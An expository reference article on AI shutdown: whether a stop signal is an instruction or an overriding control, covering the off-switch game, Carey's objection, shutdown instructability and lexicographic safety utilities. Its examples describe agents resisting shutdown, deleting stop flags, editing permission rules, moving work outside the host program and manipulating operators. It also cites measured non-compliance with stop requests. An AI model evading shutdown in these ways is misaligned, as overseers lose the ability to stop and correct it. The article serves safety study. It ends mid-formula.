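# Instruction and control in AI shutdown: whether a stop signal is a command to the agent or a channel that overrides it

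## What it means to instruct an AI system and what it means to control it

People can tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system to stop, as they would tell an employee, or they can use a mechanism that halts it regardless of what it would have done next. The difference hardly matters for most software, because an ordinary program cannot weigh a stop command against anything else. It matters for systems that choose their own next step, because such a system can receive a stop message, process it correctly and carry on working. Researchers in AI safety have studied the problem formally since at least 2015, and they still disagree about whether "unplugging" a machine is just another instruction to it.

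### Agents, policies and host programs

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective or task, such as a score in a game, a customer's request, or a numerical reward that a training procedure adds up. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents the policy as a function π that takes a state and returns a probability for each available action, and identifies the agent with that function. This makes agents easy to compare, because "a different policy" means a different agent in the same position, with the same tools and operator.

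The definition also applies to language models. In Gunter and colleagues' construction, the states are numerical encodings of the text the model receives (plus some side information), the actions are the tokens, or fragments of text, that it can output, and the policy is the model itself. The description doesn't need to include an objective, so a trained model has a policy whether or not anyone can say what it is pursuing.

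A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a host program, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out the actions its output requests. Developers often call this software a "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no request. Bolin calls the program the "agent", but here the word means whatever chooses the actions, which in Codex is the model.

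### Four ways to stop a deletion

Suppose a company sets an agent to free up space on a file server by deleting files that nobody has opened for three years. An hour into the job, the operator notices that a folder of signed contracts is disappearing and wants the agent to stop. Five links connect the operator to the files:

- the operator sends a signal;
- some trace of it reaches the agent as an observation;
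- the policy turns the observation into a decision;
- the host program turns the decision into an action, here a delete command;
- the action has its effect, and the files are gone.

The simplest thing the operator can do is type "stop". The word joins the text that the model reads, so it enters the chain at the observation. Depending on its policy, the model may then end the task, finish the current folder first, or treat the message as a forgery. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave the same stop requests to seven models partway through command-line tasks. When the models could not check who had sent the request, non-compliance ranged from 3.7% to 47.5% across models. Even a compliant model may read the message late. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, a message that the user types while tool calls are running waits in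 a queue until those calls finish, so a delete command already under way would delete everything on its list.

The operator could instead set a flag by changing the content of a small file on the server from "run" to "halt", with the agent instructed to check the file before each batch. A flag leaves less room for argument about wording, but it still reaches the agent as an observation, and it also depends on the agent checking the file. Unix-like operating systems have a similar mechanism in SIGTERM, the signal that requests a program's termination. *Signals*, a chapter of a beginners' guide, explains that SIGTERM gives a program the chance to follow its own procedure for an orderly shutdown, such as cleaning up after itself. What happens next depends on how the program handles the signal. This is not true of SIGKILL, which the Debian manual lists among the signals that a program cannot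 catch, block or ignore.

The effect of the flag depends on which software reads it. If the host program checks it before every action and stops when it finds "halt", the model's opinion of the flag no longer matters. The operator is in effect using a different route, one that intervenes between the model's decision and the action. The model can still request deletions, but the host program won't carry them out. Claude Code offers two versions of this control. Pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call immediately, and a permission rule written as "Bash(rm *)" blocks matching delete commands when the model attempts them. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces such rules, and that instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

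How much a restriction prevents depends on how broadly it is defined. A rule that blocks only the command "rm", for example, does not stop a short Python script from deleting the same file. The University of Vermont's support page *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* distinguishes permission rules, which the host program evaluates before a tool runs, from a sandbox, which the operating system enforces on a command and every process it starts, regardless of what the command does.

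Finally, the operator can cut the power. This intervenes at the bottom of the chain, below the action, by removing the electricity that the other links need. The operator must know which machine to unplug, because the model may be running in another company's data centre, the host program on an office computer, and the files may be on a third machine. Unplugging the file server stops the deletions but also interrupts everyone else's work, and a disk that loses power during a write may be damaged. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for a condition in which the halted system does no further harm, and cutting the power does not always produce one.

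### A working test

The following test is this reference's own. A signal is control to the extent that the system halts whatever the agent's policy is, and instruction to the extent that halting depends on the policy. To put it as a probability, take a class of policies Π and a signal z, and let

h(π) = P(halt | do(z), π) for each π in Π

be the probability that the system halts within some agreed time after the operator sends the signal, when the agent runs policy π. The lowest value of h across the class measures how far the signal is control. The gap between the highest and the lowest measures how far it is instruction.

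Let h be the probability that a stop signal halts the system when the agent follows a given policy. A typed "stop" may have h close to 1 for some policies and close to 0 for others, which makes it almost purely an instruction. A power switch with a loose contact that works nine times in ten has h = 0.9 for every policy, so it is a form of control, though an unreliable one. A disconnected button has h = 0 for every policy and is neither instruction nor control.

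The notation do(z) comes from causal modelling and means that someone sets the signal by intervention instead of waiting for it to arrive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use it to define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a human request to shut down and S = 0 means that the system, including any subagents it has created, has shut down. Without the intervention, the definition would cover only requests that people actually make, and an agent could satisfy it by persuading its operator never to make one.

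Obedience in this sense is a property of a single policy, while the test compares many. A signal can be an instruction even if the agent obeys it perfectly, because a different policy would have gone on deleting. Calling a signal an instruction therefore implies nothing about how reliably a particular agent follows it. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this, since it represents the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables. A human command can then halt the system whatever the agent decides (their example is pulling the plug on a robot), and an agent can also decide to obey but fail to shut down because subagents it created earlier keep running.

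*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) draws a similar distinction in terms of the agent's actions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that the action the policy selects is the action that takes place. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent runs policy π. Without interference, this probability is π(a | s). In a complete override, P_A(halt | π, s) = 1 for every π, so changing the policy has no effect on the action that takes place.

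Whether a channel counts as control depends on the class Π, and a careless choice of Π can make the test worthless. A typed "stop" counts as control if Π contains only policies that obey, while very few channels qualify if Π contains every program the hardware could run. A sensible class includes the policies that would make an operator want to stop the system, because a shutdown button exists for the event that all other assurances have failed, including the assurance that the system is listening to its operators (Carey, 2017, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*).

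### Before and after the signal

The test as stated implicitly assumes that the channel is intact when the operator uses it, so two versions are needed. In the first, the policies in Π behave identically until the operator sends the signal and differ only afterwards. In the second, they may also differ beforehand, when the agent could have changed the channel. The second class of policies contains the first, so the lowest value of h in the second version is either the same as in the first or lower.

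In the file-deletion example, control could weaken considerably. The flag is a small file that possibly nobody has opened for three years, and a policy that applied the task literally would delete it in the first hour. An agent with administrator rights could also edit the host program's permission rules, or hand the remaining deletions to the server's own scheduler, where they would run after the host program had stopped. None of this requires a motive to avoid shutdown. *Can’t we just unplug it?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise treats the mechanics that make a system hard to unplug separately from its incentives.

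| Route | Where it enters the chain | Policies differ only after the signal | Policies may also differ before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing "stop" | Observation | Halting depends on the policy | Halting depends on the policy |
| Flag that the agent reads | Observation | Halting depends on the policy | The agent may also have removed or rewritten the flag |
| Host program refuses | Between decision and action | Every policy halts, if the refusal covers every kind of action | The agent may have edited the rules or started work outside the host program |
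| Cutting the power | Beneath the action | Everything on that machine halts | The agent may have moved the work to another machine |

Carey quantifies the difference with a small game. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has given the machine the wrong reward function, and an independent 50% chance that the human's preferences are ones for which the machine's mistaken course loses the human 50 units. Both happen in 5% of cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5 units. If the machine can decide whether to follow a shutdown instruction, the faulty version ignores it, and the human loses on average whatever orders they give. If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on instruction, which Carey treats as equivalent to a "hard override" of its action, the human can secure an expected value of 0.9. Carey then adds a path that lets the machine avoid ever reaching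 the state where the button works. The faulty machine takes it, and the expected loss returns, even though the override would still work if the machine reached that state.

Other formal models make the same distinction. In *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the agent acts once before the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button and once after. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent in a simulated grid of rooms can ignore a shutdown tile when crossing it, or disable the tile beforehand by pushing a button.

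Much of what researchers mean by corrigibility also concerns an agent's conduct before the signal. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, evading or manipulating the people who give it. Soares and colleagues set four requirements for such an agent. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. An agent that deleted the flag and told nobody would fail these requirements before anyone tried to use the flag. Soares and colleagues add that simple agents are easy to shut down with a button, and that problems begin once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or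 manipulating the people who would press the button.

The shutdown problem is the narrower task of designing a useful agent that shuts down when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the signal. The agent must be useful because a machine that did nothing would otherwise qualify. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out an influential version by Elliott Thornley, in which the agent must also pursue its goals competently while the shutdown button is unpressed. Thorstad amends this version by replacing the button with a shutdown request of any kind and by dropping the ban on causing the request, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

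Researchers and engineers hold four positions on what a stop signal is. The first is that it is an instruction the agent has reason to follow because it carries information about what people want. The off-switch game is a simple formal model of this idea. The second ranks the instruction above all others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, gives separate safety objectives lexical priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of safety. The third regards unplugging as an instruction like any other, except that it is physically enforced. The fourth treats shutdown as a separate control channel that overrides the agent, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes mechanisms of this kind that bypass the agent's reasoning.

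## Shutdown as an instruction the agent has reason to follow

When an operator tells an agent to stop, the instruction is evidence that someone watching the task thinks it is going badly. An agent whose objective is to do what people want can use that evidence. It may then keep the stop signal working and act on it without anyone forcing it to, because ignoring the signal would make the agent worse at its job.

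*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its standard form. It starts from the familiar worry that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once switched off, so it has a reason to disable its switch even if it has no drive to survive. The paper's remedy is to have the robot maximise value for a particular human without knowing exactly what that human values. In models of this type, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) or assistance games, the human and the machine share one utility function, but only the human knows it.

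### The off-switch game

The game concerns a single action that the robot could take. Let U be the action's value to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- it can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for instance), which is worth U;
- it can switch itself off, which is worth 0;
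- it can announce the action and wait, after which the human either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the better of the other two options. The gap between them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as Δ, is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. It equals the smaller of the expected gains the robot would give up by switching itself off and the expected losses it would cause by acting without asking. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both quantities are above zero and waiting is strictly the best option.

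Suppose the agent clearing a file server reaches a folder that nobody has opened for three years. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the folder being clutter, in which case deleting it is worth +10, and 0.4 to the folder holding signed contracts, in which case deleting it is worth -10.

| Agent's move | Clutter (0.6) | Contracts (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | +10 | -10 | 2 |
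| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than deleting, which is the expected loss that the operator's veto prevents (0.4 × 10). The agent can reach this answer without valuing obedience or recognising anyone's authority. A stop from an operator who never errs also lowers the agent's estimate of the deletion's value from 2 to -10, so carrying on would defeat its own objective.

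This works only because the operator's choice depends on what is in the folder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such a choice with a lightning strike, which also switches a robot off but gives it no information. If the operator tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 1 and deleting would still be worth 2, so the agent would do better to disable the switch.

The argument closely resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the connection with an example from Stuart Russell, who also worked on the original game. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally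 likely to be anything from -40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Proposing the hotel first is worth 18, because Alice approves with probability 0.6 and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If the range runs from -10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. Rob is now 90% sure that Alice would approve and still has a reason to ask, but the expected gain is only half a unit, which even slight annoyance at the question could outweigh.

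### Operators who make mistakes

Suppose that the file server's operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the folder contains. Waiting then pays off when the folder is clutter and the operator says so, and does damage when the folder holds contracts and the operator waves the deletion through:

0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 - 10e

Waiting is worth more than the 2 that the agent expects from deleting at once only if the operator's error rate, e, is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if the operator errs one time in ten, but the agent expects a better result from bypassing an operator who errs more than four times in ten.

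In the game, the switch works once the robot has decided to wait. A typed "stop" is different because the agent makes another decision after reading it, so it can value the information in the instruction without obeying it. Here both versions have the same threshold, e = 0.4. With e at 0.1, a stop raises the probability of contracts from 40% to about 86%, and the value of continuing falls to about -7. With e at 0.4, a stop raises the probability only to 50%, and continuing is worth exactly 0. If e were higher than 0.4, the agent would read the message, update its beliefs correctly and still delete the folder. If it knew that the operator always gave the wrong answer, it would treat every "stop" as permission.

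If the agent is certain that the deletion is worth +10, it has no incentive to wait for the operator. Deleting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 - e), so the agent gains nothing by asking a perfect operator and has a reason to bypass an imperfect one. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

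They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, and let C be the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Then

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] - |μ| Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections arrived at random. Later work relaxed the assumptions about belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns the human's utility from noisy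 comparisons between options, and again finds that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility.

A designer who makes the agent as unsure of itself as possible gives up some of its usefulness. In simulations with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

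Some changes to how the agent reasons can also remove the incentive. Neth points out that some decision rules, including rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome, can favour avoiding information. An agent that gives any probability, however small, to updating its beliefs incorrectly will also sometimes do better to refuse free evidence. Such doubt would be reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and a real machine could at best approximate it.

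The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a human and an AI with different private information. Letting them communicate never lowered their shared expected payoff, but a limited amount of communication could make the AI defer less. A message that improves the joint decision can also reduce the AI's need for the human's judgement.

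*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, describes a different problem, which arises with repetition. If the human stops the agent's first proposal in a series of 100 rounds, the agent learns that this proposal was bad, but not that every other action is. Shutting down would forfeit 99 chances to do something useful, so the agent does nothing for that round and then proposes something else. On the file server, it would leave the contracts alone and move on to the next folder, which may not be what the operator meant. The post restores deference by giving the human a third reply, "wait", so that "shut down" can mean that nothing the agent might do is worth doing. What the agent can learn from a stop therefore depends on which other replies the operator could have given.

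### Carey's objection: a wrong model of what people want

These calculations assume that the agent has the correct formula for what the human values and only has to learn the details. Carey asks what happens if the formula contains a mistake. His game from the previous section shows that the agent can lose its reason to obey a stop order even while it remains uncertain and updates its beliefs by the standard rules.

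The human has a preference parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which the machine cannot observe. A risky course of action is worth 2 - 52θ to the human, which is 2 if θ is 0 and -50 if θ is 1. A safe course is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. A correctly programmed machine has good reason to listen to the human, because the better course depends on θ and only the human knows θ. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine values the risky course at 2 + 52θ.

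Suppose that θ is 1 and the machine is faulty. The human recommends the safe course. The machine calculates that the risky course is worth either 2 or 54, and takes it because both figures are higher than the safe course's value of 1. Partway along, it reaches a state in which the human can order it to shut down, and the human does so. The machine continues because it values shutting down at 0, and the human loses 50.

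Uncertainty about θ does not help, because no value of θ makes shutting down the best choice under the faulty formula. The machine's model of the human allows for random slips less than 1% of the time, and a slip is the only remaining explanation for the order. Apart from such slips, a human who always gives the right orders gets an average of 1.5 from the correct machine and -24 from the faulty one. The game is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.5 - 0.1 × 24 = -1.05, and the human would do better not to play.

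A one-in-ten error rate also understates the problem, because in this game the button is needed only when the machine is faulty. The correct machine takes the safe course when the human recommends it, so nobody needs to stop it. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remains true, but it covers the machines that behave well without a shutdown order.

Carey also looks for a reward that would keep the hard-coded machine from avoiding the state in which its button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly, so the game has no value. Another fix is utility indifference, which adjusts the objective so that the machine's expected value is the same whether or not the stop signal is sent. In a simple version, safety depends on trivial incentives, because the machine leaves the button alone if avoiding it brings a trivial loss but avoids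 it if doing so brings a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

One proposal for catching mistakes in the machine's model has the machine follow orders for a trial period and act independently only if the model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a machine that would pass this test despite being unable to tell a good action from a bad one. It gives both actions the same label, predicts with perfect accuracy that the human will choose the action with that label, and performs the bad one after the trial ends. He would prefer shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify rather than on the machine's entire model of human values.

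Learning can cause similar trouble without any major bug. As an agent gathers evidence, it becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to defer. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It may do little harm if the agent has learned the truth, but an agent that a wrong assumption has made confidently mistaken will interpret later objections as human error.

### A request as a warning

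A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, replies to Carey that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is fair, but methods differ greatly in how much has to be right. A hard-coded stop needs one small piece of software to work, while the off-switch game needs a sound prior, reward formula and model of human error.

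A more substantial defence is that the failures may be mild. In the cases that *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines, agents that decline to shut down mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. Carey's faulty machine is an exception, since it does what the human told it not to do. A commenter on the post usefully points out that human irrationality does limited harm if the agent knows how people go wrong, and that serious problems start when the agent's model of people is wrong.

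Thorstad makes a broader case for the informational view in reply to Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), whose theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares this with walking his dog. The dog picks something up because, other things being equal, it prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but it drops the thing when Thorstad asks. Its unconditional preference for eating is consistent with a preference for dropping the item on request.

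A request to shut down can give an artificial agent two reasons to stop. The request is a credible sign that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people can say how worried they are. It also means that continuing would go against someone's wishes. Disabling a shutdown button may have the same physical result whether nobody has mentioned the button or someone has asked the agent to shut down, but an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between the two cases.

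Some invented figures illustrate how strong the warning could be. Suppose continuing a task is normally worth 10 but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster worth -5,000, so the expected value of continuing is about 5. Suppose also that people ask the agent to stop in 90% of the cases that would end in disaster and in 1% of the others. A request then raises the probability of disaster from 0.1% to about 8%, and the expected value of continuing drops to about -404. An agent with these beliefs would shut down willingly, even though disaster is still unlikely.

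The request's effect depends on how much the agent trusts the people making it. If the agent instead thinks that people raise false alarms half the time, the same request raises the probability of disaster only to about 0.18%. Continuing is still worth about 1, so the agent carries on.

Thorstad replies that his opponents' argument assumes agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically, and that his opponents must defend this assumption. He argues that showing agents will not always do what people want falls far short of showing that they will cause a catastrophe after an explicit warning. He has a point about the burden of proof when the question is how much risk AI poses. But Carey's scenario assumes this kind of confusion in a tenth of machines, and a designer deciding whether to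 install a stop button does not need to show that confusion is common, because the button is for the cases in which it occurs.

### Shutdown instructability

Even a well-informed agent can have reason to disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues: when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from the same assistance game but combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities, which can give one good lexical priority over another. Carey and Everitt set aside the agent's reasons and define how an agent and its overseer must behave for the overseer to be in control. They call this property shutdown instructability,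 and it has three conditions.

**Obedience**, the condition from the previous section, requires the agent to shut down with probability 1 when an intervention sets the human's request to "shut down". Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If it would respond to such a request by opening a new window and carrying on, it is not obedient, even if no user ever asks to leave. Carey and Everitt call an agent "weakly shutdown instructable" if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the requests people actually make.

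**Vigilance** requires that the human request shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down. The human may ask more often than this. The agent's policy must ensure that this condition holds, so the agent may not deceive the human or withhold information in a way that prevents a necessary request.

**Caution** requires that shutting the agent down leave the human with an expected value of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could obey every shutdown request but make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would never send one. On the file server, an agent that reorganised the contracts by deleting the originals before writing the new copies would fail this condition, because stopping it between the two steps would destroy the contracts.

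Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent's policy has a non-negative expected value for the human. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, an obedient agent does so, and the human gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, the agent's policy is by definition at least as good as shutdown. The policy's expected value is therefore no lower than that of shutdown, which caution keeps at or above 0.

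Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the human would do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. This must hold even if the human changes their mind about what is valuable, as long as the change does not undermine vigilance. Non-obstruction distinguishes an agent under human control from one that merely guesses well. For example, the chatbot could manipulate the user into requesting the opposite of what they otherwise would have, and then do the opposite of what they say. This policy shuts down whenever it should, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the policy would have an expected value of -1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

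A CIRL agent can choose this sort of policy. In another of their examples, an operator has one of three preferences, and manipulation may scramble the operator's report in a predictable way. The agent manipulates the operator and then decodes the report. This beats obedience, which means leaving the operator alone and following the report, if the agent has the right model of how manipulation works, but it yields -2/3 if the model is wrong. Obedience yields 2/3 under either model. It gives up a little value but avoids the dependence Carey objected to, since its result doesn't rest on the agent's theory of the operator.

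Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. The agent may not use threats or deception to avoid shutdown, but it may influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions on other subjects, provided that letting it continue is worthwhile overall. In Carey and Everitt's example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues' looser idea of corrigibility rules out attempts to manipulate, whereas shutdown instructability depends only on behaviour and its consequences. This makes it easier to test, since the tester doesn't have to establish what the agent intends.

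Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that is certain to produce a shutdown-instructable agent if one is possible. It chooses the policy that does best at the task among those that satisfy all three conditions. The algorithm is hard to use because of the inputs it needs. Obedience requires the agent to understand what counts as shutting down, including for any other agents it has delegated work to. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less use for a stop instruction.

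## Shutdown as an instruction ranked above all others

An agent that treats "stop" as evidence will carry on if it thinks the operator is wrong often enough. Ranking the instruction above all others removes this threshold. The stop signal is still a message that the agent's policy has to act on, but the agent's objective puts compliance above the task, so the agent halts regardless of its opinion of the operator, even when it is certain that halting is a mistake.

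### Why a fixed penalty fails

A simple way to give a stop instruction special weight is to penalise the agent for ignoring it. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon work out when this succeeds in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They describe each of the robot's options as a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about the task. The human's command, a\*, is coded the same way. As in the shutdown problem, the robot should neither block a shutdown the human has ordered nor cause one the human hasn't. As with an emergency stop, the value of stopping should also not depend on the task.

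Given this independence, the robot's utility must be a sum, ν₁(a) + ν₂(x), with one term for shutdown and one for the task. If ν₁ always favours running, the robot has a reason to block an ordered shutdown. If it always favours shutting down, the robot has a reason to cause a shutdown that nobody ordered. This is how Thornley's result about shutdown buttons appears in their model. The shutdown term therefore has to depend on the command. The robot earns a bonus for running when the human wants it to run and for shutting down when the human wants it off, and the bonus must be larger than any difference the task could make. (Losing a bonus for compliance has the same effect as paying a penalty for evasion.)

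That condition is hard to maintain. Suppose the agent on the file server earns 10 for each folder it clears and 100 for complying with the operator's latest command, and the operator has just typed "stop".

| Folders left | Stop (sum) | Carry on (sum) | Stop (ranked) | Carry on (ranked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 30 | (1, 0) | (0, 30) |
| 12 | 100 | 120 | (1, 0) | (0, 120) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | (1, 0) | (0, 10,000) |

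Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each folder it finishes and a bonus of 100 for obeying a stop instruction. It stops if three folders are left, but with twelve left it scores higher by forgoing the bonus and finishing the job. Raising the bonus to 1,000 only moves the break-even point from 10 folders to 100. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no better or worse than infinity plus 30, so a complying agent would have no basis for preferring good work to bad.

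Their solution is a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. In the ranked columns, the first number records compliance and the second records the value of the task. Stopping wins in every row because 1 is greater than 0, so the agent never compares the second numbers. When the operator wants the agent to keep running, every option that does so has a 1 in first place, so the second number decides and the agent continues clearing folders. Such utilities are called "non-Archimedean" because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive amount will exceed any other amount. Under the ranking, no number of cleared folders can outweigh one ignored stop order.

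If the task's total value has a known ceiling, a large enough finite bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction leads to the same choices as lexical priority. Lexical priority is needed only when there is no ceiling or the designer doesn't know it.

The ranking is also hard to teach by example. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. If those examples do not record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the robot learns whichever preference was more common. A robot trained mainly on cases where people wanted it running would learn to value running, and the problem would not show until someone tried to stop it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the shutdown layer and letting the robot learn only the task layer. This partly answers Carey's objection about programming errors, because the shutdown layer is a short comparison between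 command and action that engineers could check separately from the robot's model of what people want.

### Nayebi's five utility heads

Ranking can cover more than the moment of shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, applies it to the wider conduct that Soares and colleagues called corrigibility. He starts from the result that no single stream of reward, when maximised, can secure all the properties he wants in every environment that has a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly counts as good.

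His alternative divides the objective into five "heads", each of which scores one aspect of behaviour. The setting is a version of the off-switch game with the same three moves, but the human and the agent see different things and the agent can send messages.

| Head | What it scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing and waiting; -1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 10 |
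| Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true; -1 if any is false | 6 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the prospects of a set of other goals | 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between -B and B | 1 |

The switch-access and low-impact heads compare the effects of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The other goals in the low-impact head can include keeping shutdown possible and leaving the agent's values unchanged.

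The weights are invented for illustration, with B set to 1. The agent maximises a weighted sum, and Nayebi obtains the ranking from the gaps between the weights. With these figures, acting without approval lowers the agent's deference score by 20, from +10 to -10. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so it waits. This is the finite bonus again, and it works here because the task's value has a cap. If a designer set B too low, a task could again be valuable enough for the agent to break the rules.

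Nayebi's single-round theorem shows that, with wide enough gaps, every optimal policy proposes an action and waits whenever it can. Such a policy also doesn't change how the switch is predicted to work, sends only true messages, minimises its impact and does the task as well as these constraints allow. The result holds regardless of what the human and the agent each know, and even when the human makes random errors. It therefore avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found, that communication could make an agent defer less.

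The theorem covers the agent's decision to wait. If the human then chooses "off", the game's rules put it in a shutdown state in which the agent has no further move. The design therefore combines a top-ranked instruction to ask first with a switch that is assumed to work. It also requires approval for every action. On the file server, an operator would have to answer a question about each folder, or about each batch if the agent proposed batches.

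Deference also does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that a policy can be corrigible in the single-round game and still leave the human worse off on average. He adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to show that his design benefits the human.

A real agent would learn its heads from data and plan imperfectly. In one round, the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most C × ε. The term ε is the planning error plus four times the scoring error, and C depends on the margins by which the safety heads outweigh competing heads. If the smallest impact penalty that has to outweigh the task is 0.5, the example weights give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. If ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%.

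### Longer tasks

The multi-round theorem extends the design to agents that act repeatedly and create subagents, which inherit the five heads unchanged. It puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure at any point in the run, and on the chance that human oversight erodes gradually even if the agent never commits an outright violation. A "control meter" measures this erosion as a number that rises with the risk the designer has assigned to each action.

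These guarantees depend on how much the agent cares about the future. Let γ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. An agent might break a rule today for the sake of later rewards, so each margin Δ must satisfy

Δ > 2B_max × γ / (1 - γ)

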